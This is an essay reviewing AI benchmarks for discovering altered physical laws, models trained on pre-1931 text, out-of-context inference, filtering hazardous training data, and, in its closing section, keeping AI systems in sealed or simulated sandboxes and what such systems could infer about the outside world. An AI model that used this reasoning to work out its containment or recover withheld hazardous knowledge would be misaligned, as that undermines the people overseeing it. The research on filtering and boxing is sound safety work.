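Researchers use altered-physics worlds to stop language models from answering with a remembered textbook law. LLM-SRBench uses invented equations for the same purpose, but gives models fixed tables of data. Another approach is to train a model only on texts that predate a discovery, but altered physics lets researchers test the strongest existing models without retraining them.

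The models in these tests also choose their own experiments, which a program working from a table or a recording can't do. The choice matters even when the learner can only decide when to observe. In *Gravity-Bench-v1*, Koblischke, Jang and colleagues (2025) simulated two stars on a very elongated orbit that spend only 0.2 percent of their time near their closest approach. An expert who planned 50 observations could measure the smallest distance between the stars to within 2 percent, while 100 evenly spaced observations gave an error of 70 percent.

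### Three tests from 2025

Gravity-Bench contains 206 problems about pairs of stars, and a model may observe the stars' positions at up to 100 moments of its choice. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the five models tested, solved 49.4 percent of the problems this way and 73.9 percent when it received the complete record. The true gap is probably larger, because grading was more lenient for models with limited observations. Yet o4-mini used only 33 of the 100 observations allowed, on average. Koblischke and colleagues found that models tended to stop as soon as they had a plausible answer.

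In three of the simulations, the force of gravity falls off as 1/r^(2+α), where r is the distance between the stars, and the model has to find α. o4-mini found it repeatedly when given the complete record, but not consistently with 100 observations. An expert got within 1.7 percent using 70 carefully planned observations.

*PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) keeps the real equations and hides their context instead. The benchmark has 97 problems in which a model sets some inputs, receives the output and must find the equation within a limited number of experiments. At the easiest of four levels, the model is given a full description of the problem and could work out the answer without experiments. At the hardest, it is given no description and the variables have names like "var_1", so, as Chen and colleagues point out, it has to experiment.

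*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes an operation or an exponent in 12 familiar laws from different areas of physics to make 108 new ones. Each new law appears on its own and inside two larger systems, which makes 324 tasks. In the larger systems, the model might observe only the motion that a force produces and have to work back to the force using other equations it is given.

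GPT-5 found the right form in 75.9 percent of all tasks and 40.3 percent of the hardest ones. The scoring ignored the values of constants.

Noise at a level of 0.0001 lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12 to 16 percent, which is less than the halving under minimal noise that Wiemann and colleagues attribute to the benchmark. If that level is a fraction of the signal, the readings still contained ample information to identify a short formula, and the model used them poorly.

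Access to a programming tool helped the weaker models but slightly hurt most of the stronger ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, dropped from 50.6 to 40.9 percent. Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models used the tool to refine the first formula that fitted fairly well instead of looking for a different one.

### Twenty-two worlds with unfamiliar forces

DiscoverPhysics, which Wiemann and colleagues released in May 2026, gives a model less help. The model doesn't get a list of the relevant variables, and some worlds contain hidden particles. It is told only that the laws may differ from ours and that it must find them.

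Each of the 22 worlds is a flat plane with up to 35 particles. The model has up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each round it places test particles, usually chooses their starting velocities, and says when to measure their positions. The simulator returns the positions with 5 percent noise. The model can also propose a law with a few adjustable numbers and ask a separate program to fit them. At the end it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion.

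To pass, a model must succeed at both. The squared error of its predictions for new particles must be below 10 percent of the variance of their motion, and its explanation must score at least nine out of ten. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, marks the explanation against a rubric written by people. Wiemann and colleagues ran 11 models five times in every world:

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed in five attempts | Average explanation score, out of 1 |
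|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 |
| Four others | 0% | 0% | 0.10 to 0.23 |

With five attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 worlds at least once, GPT-5.5 passed eight, and GPT-5.4 passed only one. Since results can change this much from one version to the next, these scores are probably a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

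GPT-5.5 predicted better than Claude Opus 4.7. In the 11 publicly released worlds, it met the standard for prediction in 35 of 55 runs, compared with 25 for Claude. It came second overall because its explanations more often fell short.

The explanation scores are open to some doubt, though. In one world, Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square force and predicted the motion almost perfectly. The judge gave it five out of ten because the rubric called for a fractional Laplacian, a variant of the mathematical operator behind ordinary gravity. In two dimensions, the half-power variant produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), about 0.16. Qwen3.5's fitted constant was 0.17, so it may have found the correct law and lost marks for describing it in simpler terms.

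### One world, two attempts

In the world called "oscillator", a fixed particle alternately attracts and repels a moving one. GPT-5.5 found the law in one of its runs. At distance r from the fixed particle and at time t, the acceleration towards it is

a = 0.8 · (p₁/p₂) · cos(πt/2) / r

where p₁ is the strength of the source and p₂ is the moving particle's inertia. The force is attractive at first, vanishes at t = 1, is at its most repulsive at t = 2 and returns to its starting value at t = 4. The model has to discover all of this from the particle's positions and velocities, including the roles of p₁ and p₂.

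Wiemann and colleagues describe two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in this world that differed only in the random seed. In one, the model first sampled a wide range of positions and times and detected that the velocities rose and fell. In the second round, it measured the particles over much longer times. In the third, it inferred that the force itself must depend on time and requested a fit, which confirmed this. It submitted a correct law in the fourth round.

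The other run also began with a sweep, but the model guessed from the early motion that the force was steady and proportional to 1/r. It then measured at shorter and shorter times. At t = 0.1 the true force has lost only about 1 percent of its strength, so every new measurement agreed with the guess. A fit failed because of an error, and the model submitted the steady force in round five.

The model made the same mistake as an experimenter who times only pendulums about one metre long, but it had chosen the narrow range itself and still had 11 rounds left. In a third run it submitted a steady force after only two rounds. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), a later study that uses three of the same worlds, gives two rounds as the minimum allowed.

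### More rounds, random experiments and noise

Wiemann and colleagues also limited the two strongest models to two, four or eight rounds. GPT-5.5 was well ahead at all three limits, with better explanations and smaller prediction errors. But its explanations and pass rate hardly improved after four rounds, while those of Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving and overtook them at 16 rounds. This may be because, as the researchers believe, GPT-5.5 settles on a law early and then adjusts the numbers in it. Still, a learner with sparse observations has only a few rounds, and GPT-5.5 did better under that constraint.

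To measure how much the models gained from choosing their own experiments, the researchers replaced the models' chosen starting conditions with random ones. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did worse, and Claude Opus 4.7's performance fell more. The open-weight models did about as well with random experiments as with their own.

The effect of noise depended on the world. In a world with two particles and a force that fades exponentially with distance, explanations became much worse once noise exceeded 20 percent. The "ether" world has 26 particles, which give a model many more measurements to compare. A central particle attracts the others, and a constant force pushes everything in one direction. Claude Opus 4.7 still explained this world well at 50 percent noise. In one such run, two identical experiments gave very different positions. The model considered whether the motion might be chaotic,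 concluded that the readings were probably noisy, and planned long runs with many repeats to average the results.

This result is much better than one might have expected from NewtonBench. The models are newer, and they could respond to noise by changing their experiments.

### Particles the models did not think of

Even the strongest models failed in worlds with a hidden structure. In the "dark matter" world, 20 visible particles and ten invisible ones attract the test particles. Neither leading model proposed invisible sources in any run, although both have learned that astronomers inferred dark matter from this kind of excess pull. Claude Opus 4.7 compensated by assuming that the visible particles pulled more strongly. In one run it measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic close encounters. GPT-5.5 invented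 a spring-like force towards the centre.

Another world has 30 fixed particles of three kinds that look identical. Two kinds attract the test particles with different strengths and the third repels them. In all ten runs, the model ended up assigning the same strength to every fixed particle. Placing a test particle close to an isolated fixed particle would have revealed the difference, but neither model tried it. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out from its data that the particles differed, but then discarded the result as overfitting.

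A third world has a small extra dimension, which makes the force fall off as 1/r² near the source and as 1/r far away. A model that measures only near the source or only far away will find a law that fits its data well but fails in the other range.

Wiemann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the leading models' prediction failures in the public worlds by main cause. It attributed eight of its own 30 failures, but only one of GPT-5.5's 20, to experiments that could not distinguish between rival laws. It attributed nine of GPT-5.5's failures to never considering the right kind of law. A model's diagnosis of itself and a competitor is not strong evidence, but the researchers have published the individual classifications for others to check.

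Another eight of GPT-5.5's failures had more to do with numerical methods than with physics. In a world with a simple inverse-square force, it found the correct force in four of five runs and still failed. One of the test particles travelled straight through the source, where the force becomes infinite, and its path afterwards depended on how the simulator smoothed the force at very short distances.

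### Exploring without a task

Models in DiscoverPhysics are told that there is something to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that hint. Its benchmark, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room with a few balls and boxes and asks it to "explore freely and report what you learn". The model can push, throw and hold objects, wait, and build equipment such as pendulums and scales. Of the 15 scenes, one has ordinary physics and each of the others changes one law. In one, heavier objects fall more slowly, and in another, balls swap colours when they touch.

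GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7 percent of its runs in the altered scenes. The other 11 models scored zero.

One of GPT-6 Astra's successes came in a scene where a constant force drives the red ball north, and any push or throw switches the force off for ten seconds. The model was holding the blue ball for a planned collision test when the red ball began to move by itself. It postponed the test, timed the delay and found that pushing the blue ball also stopped the red one. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its original plan.

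In the colour-swapping scene, a red and a blue ball collided twice, and the results were consistent with the balls either exchanging colours or each flipping between red and blue. To find out which, GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red.

Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checks whether each report states the complete law, including which objects it applies to and what triggers it. It separately checks whether the recorded experiments support every claim. A report that two red balls attract each other fails the first check if it omits how the force changes with distance. GPT-6 Astra passed the evidence check in 97.6 percent of runs but stated the complete law in only 19.0 percent.

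Claude Opus 5 stated the complete law almost as often, in 16.7 percent of runs, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. These zero scores therefore make the other models look further behind at identifying laws than they were. The two models that did best on evidence were both from OpenAI, as was the judge. They may have written more careful reports, or the judge may have favoured reports that resembled its own. Yang and colleagues used no human marking that could show which explanation was right.

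They then varied the conditions for GPT-6 Astra. The percentages correspond to three runs in each of the 14 altered scenes:

| Condition | Discoveries in 42 runs | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 7 | 16.7% |
| With a task and a clue | 12 | 28.6% |
| Without tool-building | 2 | 4.8% |
| With 500 turns instead of 100 | 6 | 14.3% |

Extra turns made no difference because the model stopped after about 40 either way. The other changes were each tested in only a handful of runs, so chance could explain much of their effect. The model also received the task and the clue together, so the higher score might mean that it needed a reason to look for unusual laws, or just that the clue indicated where to look.

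The ordinary scene tested whether models would report altered physics when there was none. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports, either for claiming altered physics or for explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence. A DeepSeek model, for instance, concluded that a grey tile had less friction than the rest of the floor because a ball travelled further on it after the same push. But the ball was already moving before each push, and its starting speed could explain the difference. The judge rejected no reports from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 in this scene.

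### Enough data but the wrong law

Other tests from 2026 suggest that models often collect adequate data but fail to find the law behind it. *Unsatz* (November 2026) tested nine language models on 80 simulated worlds. Of the 64 worlds without randomness, the GPT model solved 39 and the Claude model 31, while conventional equation-finding methods and neural networks solved 14 between them.

The researchers then took the true law for each world, left its constants blank, and fitted them to the experiments that each unsuccessful model had chosen. The fitted law passed the hidden tests in 268 of 490 failed runs, so in those runs the data were good enough to determine the constants given the right form, though they may not have ruled out every wrong form. Better data would rarely have made the models' own proposed laws pass. When the researchers refitted those laws to the GPT model's experiments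 in worlds it had solved, only 11 of 197 passed.

Four models tried 18 of the worlds again with every hidden quantity recorded, and 55 of the 72 runs still failed, so hidden variables were not the whole problem either. Knowing a related law helped more. Models that had a correct law from one world solved another world with the same mechanism in 15 of 42 runs, compared with 5 of 64 for models without one. That law made little difference in a control world that lacked the mechanism. A correct law from another world serves as a background theory, as the axioms did for AI Descartes and AI Hilbert.

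Language models also struggle when the physics is familiar. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions about 105 simulated scenes with ordinary mechanics. The models had to measure the relevant quantities themselves, and their accuracy ranged from 25 to 67 percent. Chan and colleagues attribute the errors to hasty answers, inefficient exploration and poor use of the simulator's feedback, rather than to gaps in the models' understanding of physics.

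Britain's research funding agency ARIA used more generous scoring. Its paper *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a system in which several copies of a language model share the work of proposing hypotheses, choosing experiments and carrying them out. Albert has up to 24 hours to find about five hidden rules in each of five worlds. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in a world of causal relationships. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. In physics, ecology and genetics, neither model found more than three of five rules.

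These figures are the best of three runs, and wrong rules were not penalized, so a model could gain by guessing freely. ARIA also had to keep the models away from the logs of earlier runs.

In Alloy, a second ARIA benchmark, models try to make a good material from 40 compounds and are charged for each experiment. Alloy tests optimisation, so it provides little evidence about finding laws. But letting the models write code or remember strategies from earlier runs helped surprisingly little, which is consistent with the mixed effect of the programming tool in NewtonBench.

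### What the simulations leave out

The simulators give the model the coordinates of each object, so it never has to find a ball in an image or choose position as a quantity to record. The simulated worlds rarely contain more than a few dozen objects, and outside influences such as air currents are absent unless the designers add them.

Many of the readings also have no noise. Gravity-Bench has no measurement error, and *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which runs newer models on NewtonBench, also leaves noise out. *MaD Physics* (2026) is a little closer to laboratory work, because models have to weigh the quality of an observation against its cost. The noise in DiscoverPhysics is random, so Claude Opus 4.7 could reduce it by repeating an experiment. Repetition would not have helped with a badly calibrated instrument, which gives the same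 wrong reading every time.

Altering the physics doesn't entirely rule out recall. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that people designed their worlds, and physicists have already studied several of the forces. For example, a force that fades exponentially with distance has been in textbooks since Hideki Yukawa proposed one for the atomic nucleus in 1935. A model that identifies this force is partly recalling a known formula in an unexpected place. That skill is still useful, and probably common in real science.

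Experiments are also far easier in a simulation. In many of the DiscoverPhysics worlds, a model can put a particle of any mass at any distance from a source, with nothing else nearby, and start again until it runs out of rounds. Isolating a force in this way was the hard part of Cavendish's experiment.

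## What a model can infer that its training text leaves out

Researchers can also leave the physics unaltered and train a model on text that never states the law. They have built such models from old books, and developers use the same method to keep dangerous subjects out of ordinary models. In both cases, it matters whether a model can infer a fact that its training text leaves out.

The simplest way for a model to learn a withheld fact is from a document the filter missed. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, an error of one part in a thousand lets through 260 million tokens, or about 2,600 books of 100,000 tokens each.

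A model can also work out a fact from clues in several documents, none of which states it. This is called out-of-context inference. For example, if someone deleted every mention of the value of g from a model's training text but left a list of pendulum lengths in one document and their periods in another, the two lists would still be enough to calculate g.

Finally, a model can reason from general principles. If the filter removed the pendulum formula but left Newton's laws of motion, a capable model could derive the formula without any measurements.

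### What slips past a date filter

Publication date seems easy to filter by, so models trained only on old text are a good test of how well filtering works. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of classical Chinese intended partly for research on knowledge cutoffs.

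Later facts got into both English models. An old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that began before 1913. The catalogue gave the year each series started, so the filter accepted volumes printed decades later. The software that turns scanned pages into text can also add modern facts, and Levine and colleagues found that the more accurate recent systems sometimes invent them.

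An early version of Talkie, asked who was US president in 1936, named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three of his laws. The name alone would be weak evidence of a leak, because Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930 and a model might have predicted his rise. But a model could not have inferred the titles of the laws from text published before 1931. It got two of their dates wrong, which suggests that its training data contained only a little about them. The final version also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

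Luo and colleagues measured leakage with questions about 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A model had to show that it knew something about an event beyond the description in the question. The table also gives scores on the harder part of a multiple-choice school science test, where guessing gets about 25 percent. GPT-1900 is a model by the independent researcher Michael Hla.

| Model | Last year of training text | School science | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
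|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The science scores are for the models before they learned to follow instructions, and the event scores are for versions trained to do so.

Talkie seems to have leaked the most later events, but it also recalls far more of the events its training text was meant to cover. A model can pass a test for withheld knowledge just because it recalls little of anything. GPT-1900 recalls later events at about 1.5 percent of the rate at which it recalls earlier ones, compared with 1.7 percent for Talkie and 3 percent for TypewriterLM. These ratios are rough because they rest on two to nine leaked events per model, and some of the answers may have been lucky guesses. Under a stricter rule that also required the correct year, only TypewriterLM recalled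 any later event, and it recalled just one.

Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern knowledge, because developers usually rely on a modern language model to write examples or grade answers. Levine and colleagues used two Claude models, and an earlier version of Talkie wrote in the numbered-list style of web articles after this training. Hla's model learned from answers that a modern model had written freely. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting answers to words from a source passage published before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". That keeps out new vocabulary, but a modern model still wrote some of the questions and ranked the answers.

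### Asking an old-text model for relativity

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, according to 张 (Zhang, 2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*. Hassabis regards this as a test of general intelligence, and it has become known as the Einstein test.

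In a more formal version published in May 2026, a committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that preceded it. The system receives an unsolved problem of the period, worded to avoid hinting at the clues that turned out to matter. It can then request experiments, and a team supplies any results that scientists of the time could have obtained. To pass, the system must produce a theory equivalent to the historical one or better.

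The choice of 1911 makes Hassabis's version easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and by 1911 he had published it and used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on a complete physics library from that year would already have the central physical idea, but it would still need the mathematics of curved spacetime and the final equations, which took Einstein another four years. However, Einstein published in German, so a model trained almost entirely on English text, as Talkie and TypewriterLM were, might miss his papers.

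Hla's attempt, called Machina Mirabilis, used a cutoff of 1900, which also excludes special relativity and nearly all of quantum theory. The model had 3.3 billion parameters and trained on about 22 billion tokens. Hla gave it descriptions of observations that physicists of the time could have made, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the thought experiment of a person in an accelerating lift.

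Zhang reports that the model occasionally gave an interesting answer. For the photoelectric effect, one answer was that light breaks up into many separate pulses. That resembles Einstein's 1905 explanation, in which light arrives in packets of energy. But in Einstein's law, a packet's energy is also proportional to the light's frequency, which explains why dim blue light can release electrons when bright red light cannot. The model's answer contains part of the concept but none of the equation. The idea may also have been in its training text, since Newton had argued that light consists of particles and many books from before 1900 discuss his theory. Mostly the model failed, repeating the phrasing of old physics texts without connecting the observations.

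Mentioning the lift gave the model a large hint. Einstein's achievement in 1907 was to see that such a situation was relevant to gravity, and a prompt that describes it already singles it out from the rest of physics. The formal version of the test is meant to exclude this kind of help. If the model had succeeded, it would have been hard to tell how much of the discovery came from Hla.

GPT-1900's failure to derive relativity is not very informative either. The model did no better than guessing on the harder school science questions, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model of similar size, got 51.6 percent. Some of that gap comes from questions about things that did not exist in 1900, but a model that cannot answer school science questions was unlikely to derive relativity. Only 70 million tokens of TypewriterLM's training text, or 0.13 percent, come from its dedicated collection of scientific papers,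 although its books cover science too.

Better models trained on old text are possible. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. The researchers were training a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far weaker than the ones that prove theorems today, and it may be close to the limit for this method, because the supply of text from before 1931 is fixed.

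In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead use a modern model. They turn known discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms and ask the model to rediscover the solution. This lets them test much stronger models, but these models may recognise a famous idea even when the puzzle avoids its name.

### Can a language model make Einstein's leap?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models lack an ability that more text would not provide. The paper follows the philosopher Charles Peirce in dividing reasoning into three kinds: deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap to new axioms.

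General relativity is a good example for this argument because the data gave little reason to look for it. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that all objects fall with the same acceleration, which Newton's theory already allowed for. Astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A learner that only tried to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to correct, and adding a planet would have been a simpler way to correct them than assuming that spacetime is curved.

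Einstein could not have deduced his axioms, because deduction has to start from axioms. Zahavy concludes that he found them by imagining what a person would feel in a falling or accelerating enclosure. A language model has never experienced falling, so Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable and observing the result.

In the paper, Zahavy concedes that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. These include the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, the rule that falling objects follow the straightest available path through spacetime, and the requirement that the theory agree with Newton's when gravity is weak and motion is slow. Zahavy also thinks an AI system could notice on its own the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's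 theory of electromagnetism.

A program might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein the longest. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law. Their mistake was an assumption about gravitational fields that do not change with time, and finding it took two years. Zahavy suggests a program could find such a mistake by trying different subsets of the assumptions, much as AI Hilbert discarded a false axiom about light.

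For someone trying to withhold general relativity from a model, this concession matters more than the argument about the leap, because removing every text that states the theory would not be enough if the remaining texts contained its assumptions.

Zahavy's case that the leap needs bodily experience is weaker. Newton's laws are enough to work out on paper how objects fall in an accelerating room. Newton proved a closely related result in the *Principia*: if the same acceleration acts on a group of bodies along parallel lines, they move relative to one another as they would without it. A library from before 1900 therefore contains the mechanical half of Einstein's idea. Einstein then treated this as a principle that applies to all of physics, including light. That is a real leap, but Zahavy's argument doesn't show that a system needs to have felt gravity to make it.

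Zahavy's definition also has a problem. Zahavy says that the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver must guess a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids, require an abductive leap. Language models have solved many of these puzzles since late 2024. Zahavy replies that the puzzles leave out physical sensation, but this changes the claim from models being unable to perform abduction to models lacking a particular source of ideas.

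Some evidence of small leaps comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist who helped test the orbit transformer, told *Nature* this was a genuine conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions. He added that it still combined ideas already in the literature. In *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”*, the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr, 2026) discusses Zahavy's paper alongside two other results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced a three-page proof of a conjecture about networks that had been open for about half a century, and Anthropic's Fable 5 helped find a short counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. Zahavy could count both results as deduction.

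Zahavy is probably right that language models are weak at proposing new kinds of explanation, since neither leading model in DiscoverPhysics proposed the invisible particles. But a historical argument can't show that they are "structurally incapable" of it, and Zahavy's paper reports no experiment on a language model.

### Clues spread over many documents

Training text can leave out a fact but still contain enough evidence to infer it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could find a fact that its training documents only implied. They took GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had already been trained on a large part of the web, and fine-tuned them on statements about a city with an invented name, such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance from this city to a known one, but none said that the city was Paris.

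Paris is about 5,840 kilometres from New York, so it lies somewhere on a circle around New York. Its distance from Tokyo, about 9,710 kilometres, narrows the location to at most two points, and a third distance determines which one is correct. Identifying one of a thousand large cities takes about ten bits of information, and a distance accurate to 100 kilometres can supply more than seven. Three such distances are therefore ample for anyone who has them together and can consult a globe.

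During fine-tuning, the model processed each statement of a distance from City 50337 as a separate example, and each one changed its parameters slightly. Afterwards, the researchers asked it about City 50337 without repeating any of the distances or letting it reason in writing. It could identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions, such as what country the city is in. In a second test, models trained on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased. In a third, models trained on pairs of numbers x and f(x) could write a definition of the function f and calculate its inverse.

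The function test is a form of symbolic regression in which the table is scattered across the training data and the model must give the formula when asked. But the functions were simple, such as adding or multiplying by a small number. Treutlein and colleagues found that the ability was unreliable, particularly in the smaller model and for more complicated structures. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that withholding facts by leaving them out of the training text gets harder as models improve.

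Later experiments found similar behaviour in other tasks. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices that never mentioned risk, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal states of models that had learned such tasks. In many cases, fine-tuning had in effect added one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state, which pushed that state towards a concept the model had already learned.

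This explanation limits what the city experiment shows. The models' training text mentioned Paris many times and lacked only the link between Paris and a code name, so fine-tuning had to select a familiar concept, which takes few bits. If a developer removes a whole subject from the training text, the concept is missing too, and fine-tuning may have nothing to select. The result is more worrying when the secret is a link to a familiar concept, such as which known substance, person or place a redacted document refers to.

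A model that has to answer at once can struggle to combine two facts it learned separately. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts in separate documents, for instance that one person is married to a second and that the second was born in a certain city. When asked where the first person's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but often succeeded if they could write out the steps. A test of withheld knowledge that demands an immediate answer will therefore miss much of what a model can work out step by step.

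### Removing hazardous subjects

The most thorough public test of filtering training data for safety is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They used a list of terms to find documents that might be relevant, then a trained classifier to select which ones to remove. The filtering added less than one percent to the computation used in training.

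The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the withheld subject and showed no loss on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about it. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. A filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning, whereas suppression leaves much of the knowledge in place, and a little fine-tuning can expose it.

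At this scale, scattered clues and the documents the filter missed restored little of the information that filtering had removed. But the filtered models could still use that information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might, so they had kept their general ability to read and apply a technical text.

Talkie shows the same ability in a harmless subject. Its training text predates digital computers, yet it could write some very simple Python programs when the prompt included a few examples. Levine and colleagues gave it 100 attempts at each problem, and all its correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models trained on the web did far better, but the old-text models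 improved slowly with size.

Filtering had a much smaller effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's 57.5-point gain.

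A likely reason is that breaking into software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. Someone who understands how a program handles its input can often work out what happens when the input is malformed. Moonshot could not remove that understanding without making the model worse at programming, one of the main uses of such models.

But the two cases differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Kimi is much larger and more capable than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A hacking test measures whether a model can complete a task, while the biology questions mostly measured whether it remembered facts. Moonshot's filter may also have missed more documents. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train models of several sizes on data filtered the same way and test each for both recall and task performance.

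### Why details are easier to withhold than laws

A random ten-digit number is about the easiest thing to withhold from a model, because nothing else in the training text gives any information about its digits. Specifying the number takes 33 bits. Once every copy is removed, a model has a one in ten billion chance of guessing it, however intelligent the model is.

The more a fact follows from other facts, the more of those facts a developer must remove to withhold it from a model. For example, even if a filter deleted the pendulum formula from every document, a capable model could still derive it from the units and Newton's laws. To withhold the formula, a developer would have to remove most of mechanics, and the model would then also fail at questions about bridges, engines and much of school mathematics.

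Many facts in physics can be only partly inferred without data. Einstein's law for the photoelectric effect says that an electron's greatest possible energy is hf − W, where f is the light's frequency, W is the energy needed to escape the metal and h is Planck's constant. A model might reach the form of this law by reasoning about why the colour of the light matters. It would need at least one relevant measurement to find the value of h, because no known principle determines that value in joule-seconds. Constants are usually the easiest part of a law to recover from data, but they can be the hardest to recover by reasoning alone.

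Nobody could have derived most details of history, so questions about events are good for detecting documents that a date filter missed. They are a poor guide to whether a model lacks later physics. If a model trained on old text can't describe the Civil Rights Act, that is evidence that its filter worked, but the model might still be able to derive a law that physicists found in the same decade.

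A weak model misses most of what its training text implies, and a stronger model trained on the same text would infer more. Machina Mirabilis, for example, was trained on Newton's mechanics and probably Maxwell's electromagnetism, but it inferred almost nothing from them. A developer who filters the training text once and reuses it for each new model therefore can't assume that the first model's test results apply to the next.

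## What a sealed or simulated environment reveals about the outside world

Filtering limits what a system learns before anyone uses it. A developer can also limit what the system observes while it runs by keeping it in a sandbox with few connections to the outside, which AI researchers call boxing. They usually discuss what a boxed system can do rather than how much it can know, which depends on what its observations reveal about the outside world.

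In *That Alien Message*, people living in a simulation decode a message from flickering stars. By the end of the story, they are fairly sure that their universe is simulated. They have also worked out that the senders' physics allows for computers far more powerful than quantum ones, and they have a theory about how such unintelligent senders could have evolved. The moral is that developers who rely on an AI system's ignorance may badly underestimate what it can infer, especially if it thinks much faster than they do.

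The senders made this easier by sending pictures of their own world. The objects in the pictures obeyed the outside laws, so the pictures contained information about those laws. A developer could instead build a simulated world that shows nothing of the real one.

Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, proposes testing AI designs in simulation sandboxes, or "simboxes", where AI agents grow up in a simulated world while researchers watch how they treat one another. The world has little technology, and perhaps magic in its place. Agents are born and die in it, and sometimes only a score leaves the simulation. Cannell argues that these agents would be even less able than people to discover that they live in a simulation, because they would lack concepts such as computation. Cannell's example is Einstein, who would at best have become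 another Pythagoras or Plato if he had been raised in a village in 400 BCE.

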